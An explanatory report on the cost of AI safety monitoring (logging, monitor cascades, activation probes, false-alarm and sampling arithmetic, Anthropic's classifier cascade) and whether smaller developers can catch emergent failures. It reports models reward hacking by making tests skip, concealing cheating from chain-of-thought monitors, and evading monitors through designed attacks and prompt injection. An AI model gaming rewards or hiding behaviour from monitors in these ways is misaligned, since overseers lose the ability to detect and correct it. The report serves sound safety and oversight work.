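# The cost of AI safety monitoring and which developers can detect unexpected failures

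## What AI safety monitoring is and what it costs

AI safety monitoring means collecting and checking records of what an AI system does, in training, in testing or in use, so that people can respond to harmful behaviour. Developers monitor because some failures are emergent, meaning that nobody designed or predicted them and they appear only once the system is running. The work takes computing power, engineers, reviewers, data and access to a model's internals. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, have much more of these resources than other developers. Whether other developers can also catch unexpected failures depends on what a monitoring system consists of and which of its costs are lower for smaller firms.

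OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a typical emergent failure. OpenAI was training a model to complete partly written code repositories so that every test passed. During training, the model found two ways to cheat that affected nearly all of its training environments, until staff noticed each one and fixed the bugs that allowed it. In one example from the research, a model wrote a few lines of code that made the testing software skip every test. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns its reward in training without doing what its designers wanted.

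Developers test models before release, but a test can only look for failures its author thought of. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026) adds that a model can behave differently on identical inputs, so one clean run proves little, and that some models can tell when they are being tested. Rao, Keller and colleagues wrote the paper for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation after three workshops with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Test prompts also differ from ordinary use because developers choose them for difficulty or severity. To partly address this, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes running the new model on a representative sample of real conversations and using its rate of misbehaviour to forecast the rate after release. This generally predicted better than traditional tests did,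 but it requires real conversations, and developers with few users have little of this data.

### From the log to the investigation

A monitoring system starts with logging. For each session the developer stores a trace, the full record of the messages, the tool actions (the commands the system ran, the files it changed) and any visible reasoning. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Participants in the workshops of Rao and colleagues reported trouble with logging wherever a system runs across many machines. Traces can also hold personal data that the developer may not lawfully share.

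People cannot read all of this, so a monitor reads it first. A monitor is a program, often an AI model itself, that reads another system's activity and flags what looks harmful. It can be as simple as a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt, such as the GPT-4o monitor OpenAI used in the reward-hacking research. This monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the chain of thought as well as the actions, because the chain of thought often contained an explicit plan to cheat.

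Training can easily weaken that advantage. When OpenAI penalised the model in training for thoughts that set off the monitor, the model cheated less often, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. Flawed rewards can also make cheating harder to detect. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained with such rewards cheated at least 59% of the time on coding tasks, and the monitors largely failed to identify it. Some of the chains of thought had shrunk to short phrases that contained no evidence a monitor could use.

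An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical states instead of text. The model has to compute these states anyway, so a probe can be very cheap to run, but whoever runs it needs access to them.

Every monitor makes two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of harmful cases it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for 22 language models on 3,010 examples, half harmful and half harmless. Models with a lower miss rate mostly had a higher false alarm rate. The open-source models, which a developer without much money might prefer, consistently missed more harmful cases than the proprietary ones.

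Because harmful sessions are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more alarms than a team can review. Suppose a hypothetical product handles 100,000 sessions a day and 20 of them are harmful. A monitor with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate catches 18 of the 20 and raises about 1,000 false alarms. At ten minutes per alarm, review takes about 170 hours a day, which would occupy about 21 full-time reviewers.

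The usual answer is a cascade, in which a cheap monitor checks everything and passes suspicious cases to more expensive ones. In the invented example, a second monitor would read only about 1% of the sessions. If it cleared 95% of the false alarms but also dismissed two real cases that the first monitor had flagged, people would have about 66 cases left to read, or 11 hours of work.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a cascade of this kind for the company's own research. Activation classifiers check every token, or fragment of text, the model produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the tool actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research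 teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The system is useful largely because it stops the run by default when there is doubt. If nobody has the authority to act on what a monitor detects, it only records the damage, some of which is permanent. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) observe in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that nobody can recall data once an agent has sent it out.

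After the pause, staff investigate what happened and change the system so that it would catch the same failure again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such investigation. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not captured. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually, but the sequence as a whole did not. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can halt it. When staff replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is the company's assessment of its own work, but the order of events gives a fair picture of the last stage.

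### Misuse and misbehaviour

Much of this monitoring predates concern about emergent failures. Developers also use it against misuse, where a person causes the harm. A user might split a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces, or an outsider might plant an instruction in an email that an AI agent will read. When the model itself misbehaves, nobody has asked for the harm. Developers can use the same logs and reviewers for both problems, but the monitor has to look for different things.

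An experiment by Pramod and colleagues shows how much the difference matters. They tested a monitor that reads the whole conversation and judges the intent of the tasks in it. Its score was the chance that it rates a random harmful session above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The monitor scored 0.96 on split-up requests but only 0.52 on planted instructions. When told to judge the agent's actions instead, it scored 0.95 and 0.99 respectively. A single AI model wrote nearly all of the test sessions, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Both attacks also begin with a person, so the experiment does not directly measure an agent's own misbehaviour. Still, a filter that checks what people ask for will not flag an innocent request, even if the agent then does something harmful, so a developer that has bought one against misuse should not assume that it covers emergent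 failures.

### Costs that grow with use and costs that do not

Computing power is the cost that developers mention most. The standard measure is monitoring overhead, the computing power used for monitoring as a share of the computing power used by the activity being monitored. OpenAI puts its own overhead at roughly 20%. The figure depends heavily on the monitor's design. In a session of 100 equally long messages, a monitor that reads each message once reads 100 messages. One that rereads the whole conversation at every message reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050, unless the software can reuse earlier work. The extra reading improved detection in tests by Pramod and colleagues. With false alarms held to 10%, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78% of the split-up attacks, and one that also saw the earlier conversation caught 94%.

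Reviewers also need more time as use grows, because more sessions produce more alarms. A small firm has fewer sessions, so it has fewer alarms to read.

Other costs hardly depend on traffic. Engineers have to build the logging, the monitors and the means of stopping a run whether the product has a thousand users or a hundred million. Someone has to attack the monitor to find out what it misses, and someone has to be available to respond to alarms at any hour. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and illness. A firm can put staff on call at home for less money, but the person on call still has to understand the system well enough to meet a 30-minute deadline at four in the morning.

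Labelled data is another cost. To measure a monitor's miss rate, a developer needs examples it already knows are harmful, and these are expensive to make. For the subtlest category in their benchmark, Yang and colleagues had two experts review each candidate and kept it as an example of misbehaviour only if both agreed. Developers also need new data over time. When Yang and colleagues trained a small open model on 153,581 examples of known misbehaviour, it improved mostly on similar cases and not reliably on new kinds, which are the ones that matter for emergent failures.

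The split between these two sorts of cost explains why a percentage overhead need not put a small firm at a disadvantage. If monitoring adds a share *p* to a computing bill *C*, and the fixed costs come to *F*, then monitoring as a fraction of the bill is

*p* + *F*/*C*.

The first term is the same for every firm that runs the same monitors, while the second is larger for smaller firms. If the overhead is 20% and fixed costs are $2 million (again an invented figure), a company that spends $500 million on computing has monitoring costs equal to 20.4% of its computing bill, and for a company that spends $5 million the share is 60%. Fixed costs do rise somewhat with size, because a larger developer has more kinds of activity to cover and more people trying to break in. But they would have to be a hundred times higher at the larger company for the smaller one's disadvantage to disappear.

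### Who the smaller developers are

Here, a smaller developer is one with far less money, staff and traffic than the frontier developers. There is no agreed cutoff, and laws that set one differ. Whether a developer trains its own models matters more than its size. A small company that trains its own can read the full chain of thought and attach probes to the model's internals, but it must also build its own monitoring and watch its training runs, where reward hacking begins.

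A downstream developer builds a product on a model that another company trained. It avoids the cost of monitoring the training and may benefit from whatever checks the provider runs, but it has less information about the model. If the model is available only as an online service, the developer generally cannot inspect its internals and may get a summary of its reasoning instead of the original. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, gives the developer access to the internals but not to the provider's staff. The provider, in turn, often does not know what the product does with the model's output. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to detect a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on samples of the training data. The team without access to the data failed, and more money would not have helped it much unless the money had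 bought that access.

### Unable or unwilling

Some developers might not pay for monitoring even if they could, though the argument so far has assumed that they all would. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* starts from developers with "only limited willingness or ability to sacrifice usefulness for the sake of safety". A developer with limited ability may take the risks seriously but be unable to slow down because a competitor is close behind, while one with limited willingness gives the risks much less priority. An outsider would see little monitoring in either case.

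Cheaper monitoring would affect some developers more than others. A developer with a limited budget could buy more safety with the same money. One that is less concerned about safety, but willing to spend up to some amount on it, might also adopt monitoring if the price fell. Lower prices do much less where a developer acts mainly to satisfy regulators, the public or its own staff, because it will choose the measures that please them, and these may not be the ones that catch failures.

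Rao and colleagues' workshop participants described both motives. Some thought that organisations avoid monitoring because of its cost. Others blamed a culture of moving fast, or said there is no incentive to build monitoring if customers will not pay for it. These are opinions rather than measurements, so they do not show how much of the gap comes from each motive. If a lack of resources were the only cause, the best-funded developers should miss the fewest failures. If one of them missed a failure despite having the money and records to catch it, there would have to be another explanation, such as low priority or nobody having thought to look.

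## A small developer's monitoring bill, worked through

Suppose a small company sells an AI agent that handles 200,000 sessions a month. Each session produces a trace of 40 messages of 750 tokens each, or 30,000 tokens in total. The company and its traffic are invented, but the prices below are list prices from autumn 2026.

### Running the monitor

Pramod and colleagues give a formula for the cost of monitoring one trace:

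*cost* = *a* × Σ ℓ(*V*ₜ) + *b* × *N* × Σ ℓ(*o*ₜ)

The first term is the cost of reading, where *V*ₜ is the part of the trace the monitor reads when it scores message *t*, ℓ is length in tokens, and *a* is the price per token read. The second term is the cost of writing, where *o*ₜ is the monitor's short explanation and score, *b* is the price per token written, and *N* is the number of times the monitor repeats each judgement so that the developer can average the scores. Both sums run over every message the monitor scores.

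Anthropic's *Pricing* lists its cheapest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. Its mid-range model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, costs $2 and $10. OpenAI's small model, GPT-6 Luna, costs the same as Haiku, and its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, costs $10 and $50.

If the monitor reads every trace once, it reads 6 billion tokens a month. If it rereads the whole history at every message, it reads 820 messages per trace instead of 40, or 123 billion tokens a month.

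| Monthly cost of reading | Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trace once | $600 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Whole history at every message | $12,300 | $246,000 | $1,230,000 |
| Whole history at every message, with caching | $1,920 | $26,700 | $192,000 |

Caching accounts for the difference between the last two rows. The provider stores text that the model has already processed and charges much less to reuse it. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal price to store text for five minutes, then 10% of the normal price to read it back on Haiku 5.5 and 5% on Sonnet 5.5. In the example, the monitor stores 6 billion tokens and reads 117 billion back. If users often pause for longer than five minutes, the company has to store the text again or pay twice the normal price to keep it for an hour.

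Writing costs less as long as the monitor's judgements are short. Pramod and colleagues limited their main monitors to 200 tokens per judgement. At that limit, writing scores for all 40 messages of every trace costs $800 a month on Haiku 5.5 and $16,000 on Sonnet 5.5. Repeating each judgement five times, as they did with the models they ran on their own hardware, would raise this to $4,000 and $80,000.

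Taking only one score can make a monitor less useful, because it leaves fewer places to set the threshold. Pramod and colleagues had an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, give single whole-number scores from 1 to 10. Counting 9 and above as an alarm flagged about 14% of harmless sessions, which was over their 10% limit. They therefore had to count only the 10s, and the monitor caught just 55% of the split-up attacks. But GPT-5.6 Luna also gave single scores and caught 96%, so some models do well without the averaging.

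Asking the monitor to reason at length before it answers is a worse use of money. With one prompt on the open-weight model Qwen3.6 27B, long reasoning raised the monitor's output from 235 tokens per trace to 23,573, and detection became slightly worse. In the example, that much output would cost about $2,400 a month on Haiku 5.5, four times the cost of reading every trace once. Across four kinds of prompt, long reasoning slightly improved detection with Gemma 4, another open-weight model, and worsened it with Qwen3.6 every time.

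The same model can also fail as a monitor without anyone noticing. With its default settings, Qwen3.6 used its entire output limit on reasoning and never gave a score. The software recorded the lowest score instead, so the monitor did no better than guessing while writing more than three times as many tokens. A company could catch this fault for free, but only if an engineer thinks to count how many different scores the monitor gives. That number had dropped from 303 to 10.

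The monitoring bill is easier to judge as a share of what the product costs to run. If the company's agent runs on Sonnet 5.5 and writes half of each trace, running it costs about $50,000 a month with caching. A Haiku monitor that rereads the history and scores every message adds about $2,700, or 5%. Running the same monitor on Sonnet instead adds about $43,000, or 85%. OpenAI's monitoring overhead of roughly 20% falls between the two, although that figure measures computing power rather than price.

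The low end of that range is very recent. GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1 per million tokens read until the end of July 2026, when OpenAI cut the price by about 80%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). By late September its successor cost $0.10, so the price of reading every trace once fell from $6,000 a month to $600 over the summer. Anthropic made a similar cut. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*, Haiku 5.5 is 90% cheaper per token than Haiku 4.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, but it uses slightly more tokens for the same task, and Anthropic puts the average saving at about 75%. Pramod and colleagues tested the older versions of both models, so their accuracy figures may not hold for the new ones.

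### Reviewing the alarms

Suppose 1 trace in 10,000 is harmful, or 20 a month. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate also flags about 10,000 harmless traces. At five minutes each, reviewing these takes 833 hours, the work of about five full-time people. Even if the monitor catches all 20 harmful traces, only about 1 alarm in 500 is real, and reviewers who see that many false alarms may well start to dismiss alarms out of habit. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the 200 false alarms take about 17 hours to review, and 1 alarm in 11 is real.

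Assuming reviewers earn $50 an hour, their work costs about $42,000 a month in the first case and $830 in the second. In the first case, the company would spend far more on reviewers than on a Haiku monitor, so a more expensive monitor could pay for itself if it raised fewer false alarms.

Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 4.2 full-time staff, before allowing for leave, and costs about $36,000 a month at the same wage. The company pays this whether the monitor raises 200 alarms or none.

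A false alarm rate of 0.1% is hard to reach with one monitor. Pramod and colleagues tried to hold false alarms to 2% with Gemma 4, but found no threshold that worked for five of six combinations of monitor design and attack type. The model gave its highest score to too many harmless sessions, and no threshold can separate those from harmful sessions with the same score. To get from 5% to 0.1%, the company would need a second check that clears 98% of the first monitor's false alarms.

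Monitors can flag sessions in which the agent behaves well, and someone has to read those too. Pramod and colleagues built sessions in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these sessions, because the steps before the refusal looked suspicious.

### How accurate affordable monitors are

AutoMonitor-Bench, a test by Yang and colleagues, gives a rough idea of what a cheap monitor can do. It pairs each harmful answer with a harmless answer to a matching task, and the pairs fall into three categories. In the first, the model breaks an explicit safety rule or writes insecure code. In the second, a misleading hint sways the model. Yang and colleagues kept these cases only if the model answered correctly without the hint and gave the hinted wrong answer with it. In the third, specification gaming,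 the model exploits a loophole to appear successful, as in the reward hacking that OpenAI found during training. The monitor reads the task and one answer, then decides whether the answer contains misbehaviour.

Yang and colleagues published detailed results for four models. They asked each model for a plain yes or no, then for a verdict with quoted evidence, and finally for a yes or no after showing it a few labelled examples.

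| Monitor: miss rate / false alarm rate | Plain yes or no | With quoted evidence | After examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% | 18% / 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% | 22% / 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% | 11% / 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% | 30% / 29% |

Changing the prompt mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many cases when it had to quote evidence, but it then flagged more than half of the harmless answers. Only Qwen3-14B improved on one measure without getting worse on the other.

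If the plain version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same false alarm rate on the company's traffic, it would raise about 72,000 false alarms a month, which would take 6,000 hours to review. The real number would probably be much lower, because many of the harmless answers in the test are responses to prompts designed to tempt a model into cheating, such as by promising a bonus for finishing today, and few customers write such prompts. All four models are also older than the cheap ones on sale in autumn 2026. Still, a developer can't safely assume a 5% false alarm rate without measuring it on its own sessions.

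The test says little about expensive monitors. Because monitoring at scale is costly, Yang and colleagues mainly chose models priced below $10 per million tokens written. Pramod and colleagues come closer to a comparison of cheap and costly monitors, since they ran the same prompt on four sizes of one model family, Qwen3.5. With false alarms held to 10%, the share of attacks caught rose with size:

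| Qwen3.5 model size (parameters) | Split-up requests caught | Planted instructions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 78% | 46% |
| 4 billion | 90% | 73% |
| 9 billion | 93% | 88% |
| 27 billion | 95% | 99.8% |

Size helped most in catching planted instructions, where the monitor must detect that the agent is following an order its user did not give. But Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger and older model, caught only 79% of these cases, so a developer cannot judge a monitor by its size or price alone.

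Even a very capable monitor can miss attacks designed to evade it. Pramod and colleagues cite SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 such attacks. With false alarms held to 1%, a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model in early 2026, failed to catch 20 of them in any of ten attempts. An emergent failure may not be so well hidden, but the result is a reason to doubt any calculation that assumes the monitor misses nothing.

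### Rare failures and traffic

A smaller developer also has a problem that money does not solve. If a failure occurs once in a million traces, the company expects to see it about once every five months and has an 18% chance of seeing it in a given month. A developer with 200 million traces a month expects 200 cases in that time, enough to notice a pattern, compare the cases and find a cause. The smaller company may get one odd trace that it cannot reproduce.

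Fewer failures do less harm, but a thousand companies of this size together have as much traffic as the large developer. They would also have about 200 failures a month in total, and almost none of them would see more than one failure. If the failures come from a model they all use, nobody would see the pattern unless the companies shared their records.

Finding no failures is also weaker evidence when traffic is low. If each trace fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failure in *n* traces is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. It falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So by this calculation, known as the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in *n* traces can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

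After a month without a failure, the company can rule out failure rates above 3/200,000, or 15 in a million. A failure that occurs ten times in a million traces could easily have gone unseen. Lowering the limit to one in a million requires 3 million traces without a failure, which the company would take 15 months to collect and the large developer about 11 hours.

These figures assume the monitor catches every failure. If it misses a share *m* of them, the limit rises to 3/(*n*(1 − *m*)), so with a 30% miss rate the clean month rules out only rates above 21 in a million. The company usually does not know *m* for a failure nobody has seen before. The rule also assumes the system stays the same. If the company switches to a new model after six months, most of what it learned about the old one no longer applies.

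### What the cheaper options miss

The company can save money by checking less often. Anthropic takes 50% off work that can wait, so reading every trace once with Haiku 5.5 would cost $300 a month. The results arrive after the session, though, so they can help the company investigate a failure but not stop it. A live monitor that rereads the history at every tenth message would cost $1,500 without caching, compared with $12,300 at every message. In the tests by Pramod and colleagues, half of the attacks with planted instructions went from the first harmful step to the completed goal in two messages or fewer. Most of these would be over before the next check. The split-up attacks were slower, with a median of ten messages.

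Random sampling reduces the cost of reading and reviewing traces, but it can easily miss rare problems. If the company checks 10% of its traces, it pays $60 for one reading with Haiku 5.5, and a 5% false alarm rate produces 1,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The sample still gives a good estimate of how often a known, common problem occurs, since a fault in 1% of sessions would appear about 200 times. But of the 20 harmful traces, the sample contains only 2 on average, and there is a 12% chance that it contains none. A failure that happens once has a 90% chance of going unread.

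Moving from Sonnet 5.5 to Haiku 5.5 would cut the company's reading cost by 95%. How much a cheaper monitor misses varies by model, so the company has to measure it. Training a small monitor on known failures can make its misses harder to notice. When Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to spot insecure code, its miss rate fell from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of only 3%. But its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 86%. A developer that tested the monitor only on insecure code would think it nearly perfect. Free monitor models also need testing on other kinds of failure, because their makers trained them on particular kinds of harm.

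The most promising way to save money is to use expensive checks only where a mistake could do serious damage. The company could have GPT-6 Astra read only the traces that contain risky actions, such as making payments, deleting files or sending data outside the company. If that is 1% of traces, the reading costs $600 a month instead of $60,000. The saving is much smaller if risky actions are common. For an agent that sends emails in 30% of its sessions, the reading costs $18,000 a month. The company can reduce the share of traces it has to read by removing permissions the agent rarely needs, which also limits the damage if the monitor fails.

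OpenAI sells a version of this called Auto-review. According to *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a July 2026 post on its developer forum, Auto-review uses the cheap Luna model to stop many high-risk actions by the main agent. In the post, OpenAI expected the feature to become about ten times cheaper.

The weakness of such a list is that it can't include failures nobody has predicted. OpenAI's model skipped its tests by writing a few lines of code. Coding agents write code all day, so no sensible developer would send every such edit to the most expensive monitor.

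Even a listed action can look harmless on its own. In one trace that Pramod and colleagues describe, the agent drafts a fake security email at message 14, commits at message 25 to sending it to employees, and emails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. The company's list would catch the emails being sent, but the first one alone might look to a monitor like a routine notice from an IT department. The monitor needs the earlier messages too, so the company should budget for a full reading of the transcript whenever a listed action occurs.

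A cascade does not require a list, but its expensive monitor checks only the traces that the cheap one flags. If the cheap monitor misses 20% of harmful traces and the expensive one misses 10% of the harmful traces it receives, the pair misses 28%.

A small random sample can partly cover this gap. For another $300 a month, GPT-6 Astra could read 1,000 traces picked regardless of the list or the cheap monitor's output. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 1,000 traces rules out only failures more common than about 1 in 330. The sample would therefore reveal a frequent fault that the cheap monitor overlooks, but would probably miss a rare one.

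## Anthropic's classifiers: how monitoring became cheaper, and for whom

A cascade costs much less to run if its first stage does not read any text. Anthropic built such a cascade to screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls its monitors Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what the model may and may not help with.

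The prototype in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) withstood thousands of hours of attacks, but it needed a lot of computing power and refused too many harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the improved 2025 version had a computing overhead of 23% and refused 0.38% of real user requests. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the overhead as 23.7% and describes the 0.38% as an increase in refusals of harmless requests. For a service with 200,000 requests a month, 0.38% is about 760 requests.

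### Three changes to the design

The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's request, and the other read the model's answer without seeing the request. An answer can look harmless without the question, and testers found ways to exploit this. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request and keeps checking the answer as the model writes it. They made it by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 3.5 (training it further for this task). Screening became about 50% more expensive because the old system had used a smaller model to read answers.

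Anthropic next introduced a two-stage cascade. A small classifier read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a classifier three times its size, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The small one could raise many false alarms because an alarm led to a second reading, not a refusal. The new system cost 27.8% as much as the old one and 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. Of that 5.4-fold reduction, a factor of three came from the updated second-stage classifier, which also ran on more efficient software, and the remaining factor of about 1.8 came from the cascade.

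The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost because it processed everything. Anthropic had already found in 2025 that reusing the main model's computation could slightly outperform a separate classifier that added about 25% overhead, though it had not yet tested the new design against attackers who could adapt to it. For the third change, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small classifier with an activation probe.

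Whenever a language model writes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, its activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

*p* = σ(*w* · *ψ* + *b*)

Here *ψ* contains the activations from all layers at that token, *w* contains the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe needs less than one ten-thousandth of the computation per token that even a small classifier with 4 billion parameters needs.

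The labels used to train a probe apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it. Many harmful exchanges begin with harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to give those high scores too. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. They also gave more weight in training to the points where the probe's score for harm was highest. On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, the probe did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

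In the final system, the probe checks everything Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then combines their scores, which works better than using either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. It costs 3.5% as much as the old system. In the earlier cascade, the second stage read 10% of traffic and cost about 6.4% as much as the old system. At that rate, reading 5.5% of traffic costs about 3.5%, so the second stage accounts for nearly all of the final system's cost.

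| System | Cost (old system = 100) | Implied computing overhead | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, as Anthropic re-created it | 100 | 23% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 34.5% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 6.4% | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.050% |

The overhead figures are estimates (3.5% of 23% is about 0.8%) and assume that the re-created system had the same overhead as the 2025 original. That assumption may not hold, because the re-created system refused 0.073% of traffic and the original 0.38%, so the two must have differed at least in their settings. Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% came before the redesign, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it.

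The overhead also depends on the size of the main model. If a company's product runs on a model no larger than Haiku, rereading 5.5% of the traffic with a Haiku-sized classifier could add around 5% to its computing bill.

A cheaper system is an improvement only if it doesn't miss more attacks. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious breach if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Testers found 13 serious breaches in about 695,000 attempts on the old system and 1 in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the old rate, they would have found 3.7 on the final system on average, with about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The evidence is stronger for the three new designs together, where testers found 8 breaches and the old rate predicts about 19. But Anthropic ran this programme itself and changed half of the questions and the rewards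 during it. Experts outside the programme did find universal attacks on the two-stage cascade, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

### What the saving required

The probe needs access to the model's internals. The second stage needs a smaller model that the developer can fine-tune. Anthropic had two generations of Haiku and an unreleased model about a third the size of Haiku 4.5.

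A developer also needs ordinary conversations to measure how often the system raises false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the earlier systems on WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, so anyone can do that part of the work. But they ran the final system in the background on Claude's traffic for all of December 2025 to learn how often it would refuse real requests.

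The final system then went through an estimated 1,736 hours of adversarial testing. At the $50 an hour assumed for reviewers in the earlier example, that would cost about $87,000. The actual cost may have been quite different, because Anthropic paid testers by results, with rewards of up to $35,000.

Suppose a developer runs its own model for $50,000 a month. Cutting the overhead from 23% to 0.8% saves about $11,000 a month, so the developer would need nearly eight months to recover the cost of one such round of testing. A developer with a thousand times the computing bill would recover it in about six hours.

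Engineering is another fixed cost. Of the paper's 29 authors, 14 worked on infrastructure for the probes and classifiers. This work affects security as well as speed, since Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could let attacks through even when the classifiers were sound.

| What the design needs | Developer of its own model | User of an open-weight model | Customer of a closed model |
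|---|---|---|---|
| Access to internals | Yes | Yes, if it runs the model itself | Generally no |
| Smaller models to fine-tune | Its own or open-weight ones | Open-weight ones | Open-weight ones, which can read only the text |
| Ordinary conversations | Its own traffic and public collections | Its own traffic and public collections | Its own traffic and public collections |
| Adversarial testing | Has to organise and pay for it | Has to organise and pay for it | May benefit from the provider's tests, but has to test its own monitors |

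A customer of a closed model lacks the access needed to run a probe on it, and money alone doesn't remove that barrier. The customer can build a cascade of monitors that read text, but can't replace the first monitor with a probe. Anthropic's figures are 27.8 for the text-only cascade and 3.5 for the one that starts with a probe. The customer may still benefit from the provider's own classifiers, but the provider chooses what they look for. A classifier for weapons questions won't detect, for example, that a travel agent's AI sometimes books the wrong passenger.

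A user of an open-weight model has this access only if it runs the model on machines it controls. If it rents the model through a service that returns only text, it is in much the same position as a customer of a closed model.

### Cheap monitors from open research

University researchers have published activation monitors that developers can build without Anthropic's resources. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, started from an ordinary probe, which gives each activation a separate weight and therefore cannot pick up a combination that matters only as a combination. Their truncated polynomial classifier adds terms for pairs of activations, then triples, and so on:

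*s* = *w*₀ + *w* · *z* + Σₖ Σᵣ *λ*ₖᵣ (*u*ₖᵣ · *z*)ᵏ

The first two terms are the ordinary probe. The vector *z* is the average of one layer's activations over the whole prompt, and *k* runs from 2 up to the highest degree the developer wants to compute. For each degree, the classifier learns 64 directions *u*, each with a weight *λ*. Raising *u* · *z* to the power *k* multiplies activations together, which lets the classifier account for combinations of them.

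Oldfield and colleagues trained the classifier one degree at a time and froze the earlier terms, so that it also works if it stops early. It can therefore act as a cascade inside a single monitor, stopping as soon as a prompt looks clearly harmful or harmless and computing the higher terms only for doubtful cases.

They tested it on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters and scored it with F1, a measure out of 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms. The fifth-degree classifier beat the ordinary probe by 0.04 to 1.4 points. It helped more with some kinds of harm, such as requests for private information about individuals, where accuracy rose by almost 10 percentage points.

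The ordinary probe's score may matter more than early stopping to a developer with little money. On Gemma 3 27B, a probe with only 5,377 parameters scored 86.9. GPT-4o-mini scored 86.6 by reading the prompts, and Llama Guard 3 8B, a free monitor model, scored 76.9. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on prompts from the same collection as the test. Stopping early saves almost no compute in absolute terms, because even the full polynomial classifier has only 1.4 million parameters, about 0.005% of the model it monitors.

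The larger burden is collecting data. Oldfield and colleagues used about 87,000 labelled prompts and did not test their classifier with far fewer. It flagged 8% and 32% of the harmless examples in two other collections. They think this is mostly because those collections define harm differently. They tested the classifier only on prompts, so it has the same gap as any filter that checks only what users ask for.

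DART, another activation monitor, follows an agent through a whole session and needs far fewer examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, fitted it with 30 harmful and 30 harmless sessions for each model, plus 40 sessions to set the threshold. After every user message or tool result, DART reads the activations *h* at one layer. It measures how far they have moved since the start of the session along a direction *u* that separates harmful from harmless sessions:

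*A*ₜ = (*h*ₜ₊₁ − *h*₀) · *u*

DART raises an alarm if *A* rises above the threshold, so several small steps can trigger it even if each looks acceptable. But harmless steps also move the activations a little, and these movements add up over a long session. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues removed from *u* the average movement in harmless sessions and the main ways harmless movements vary.

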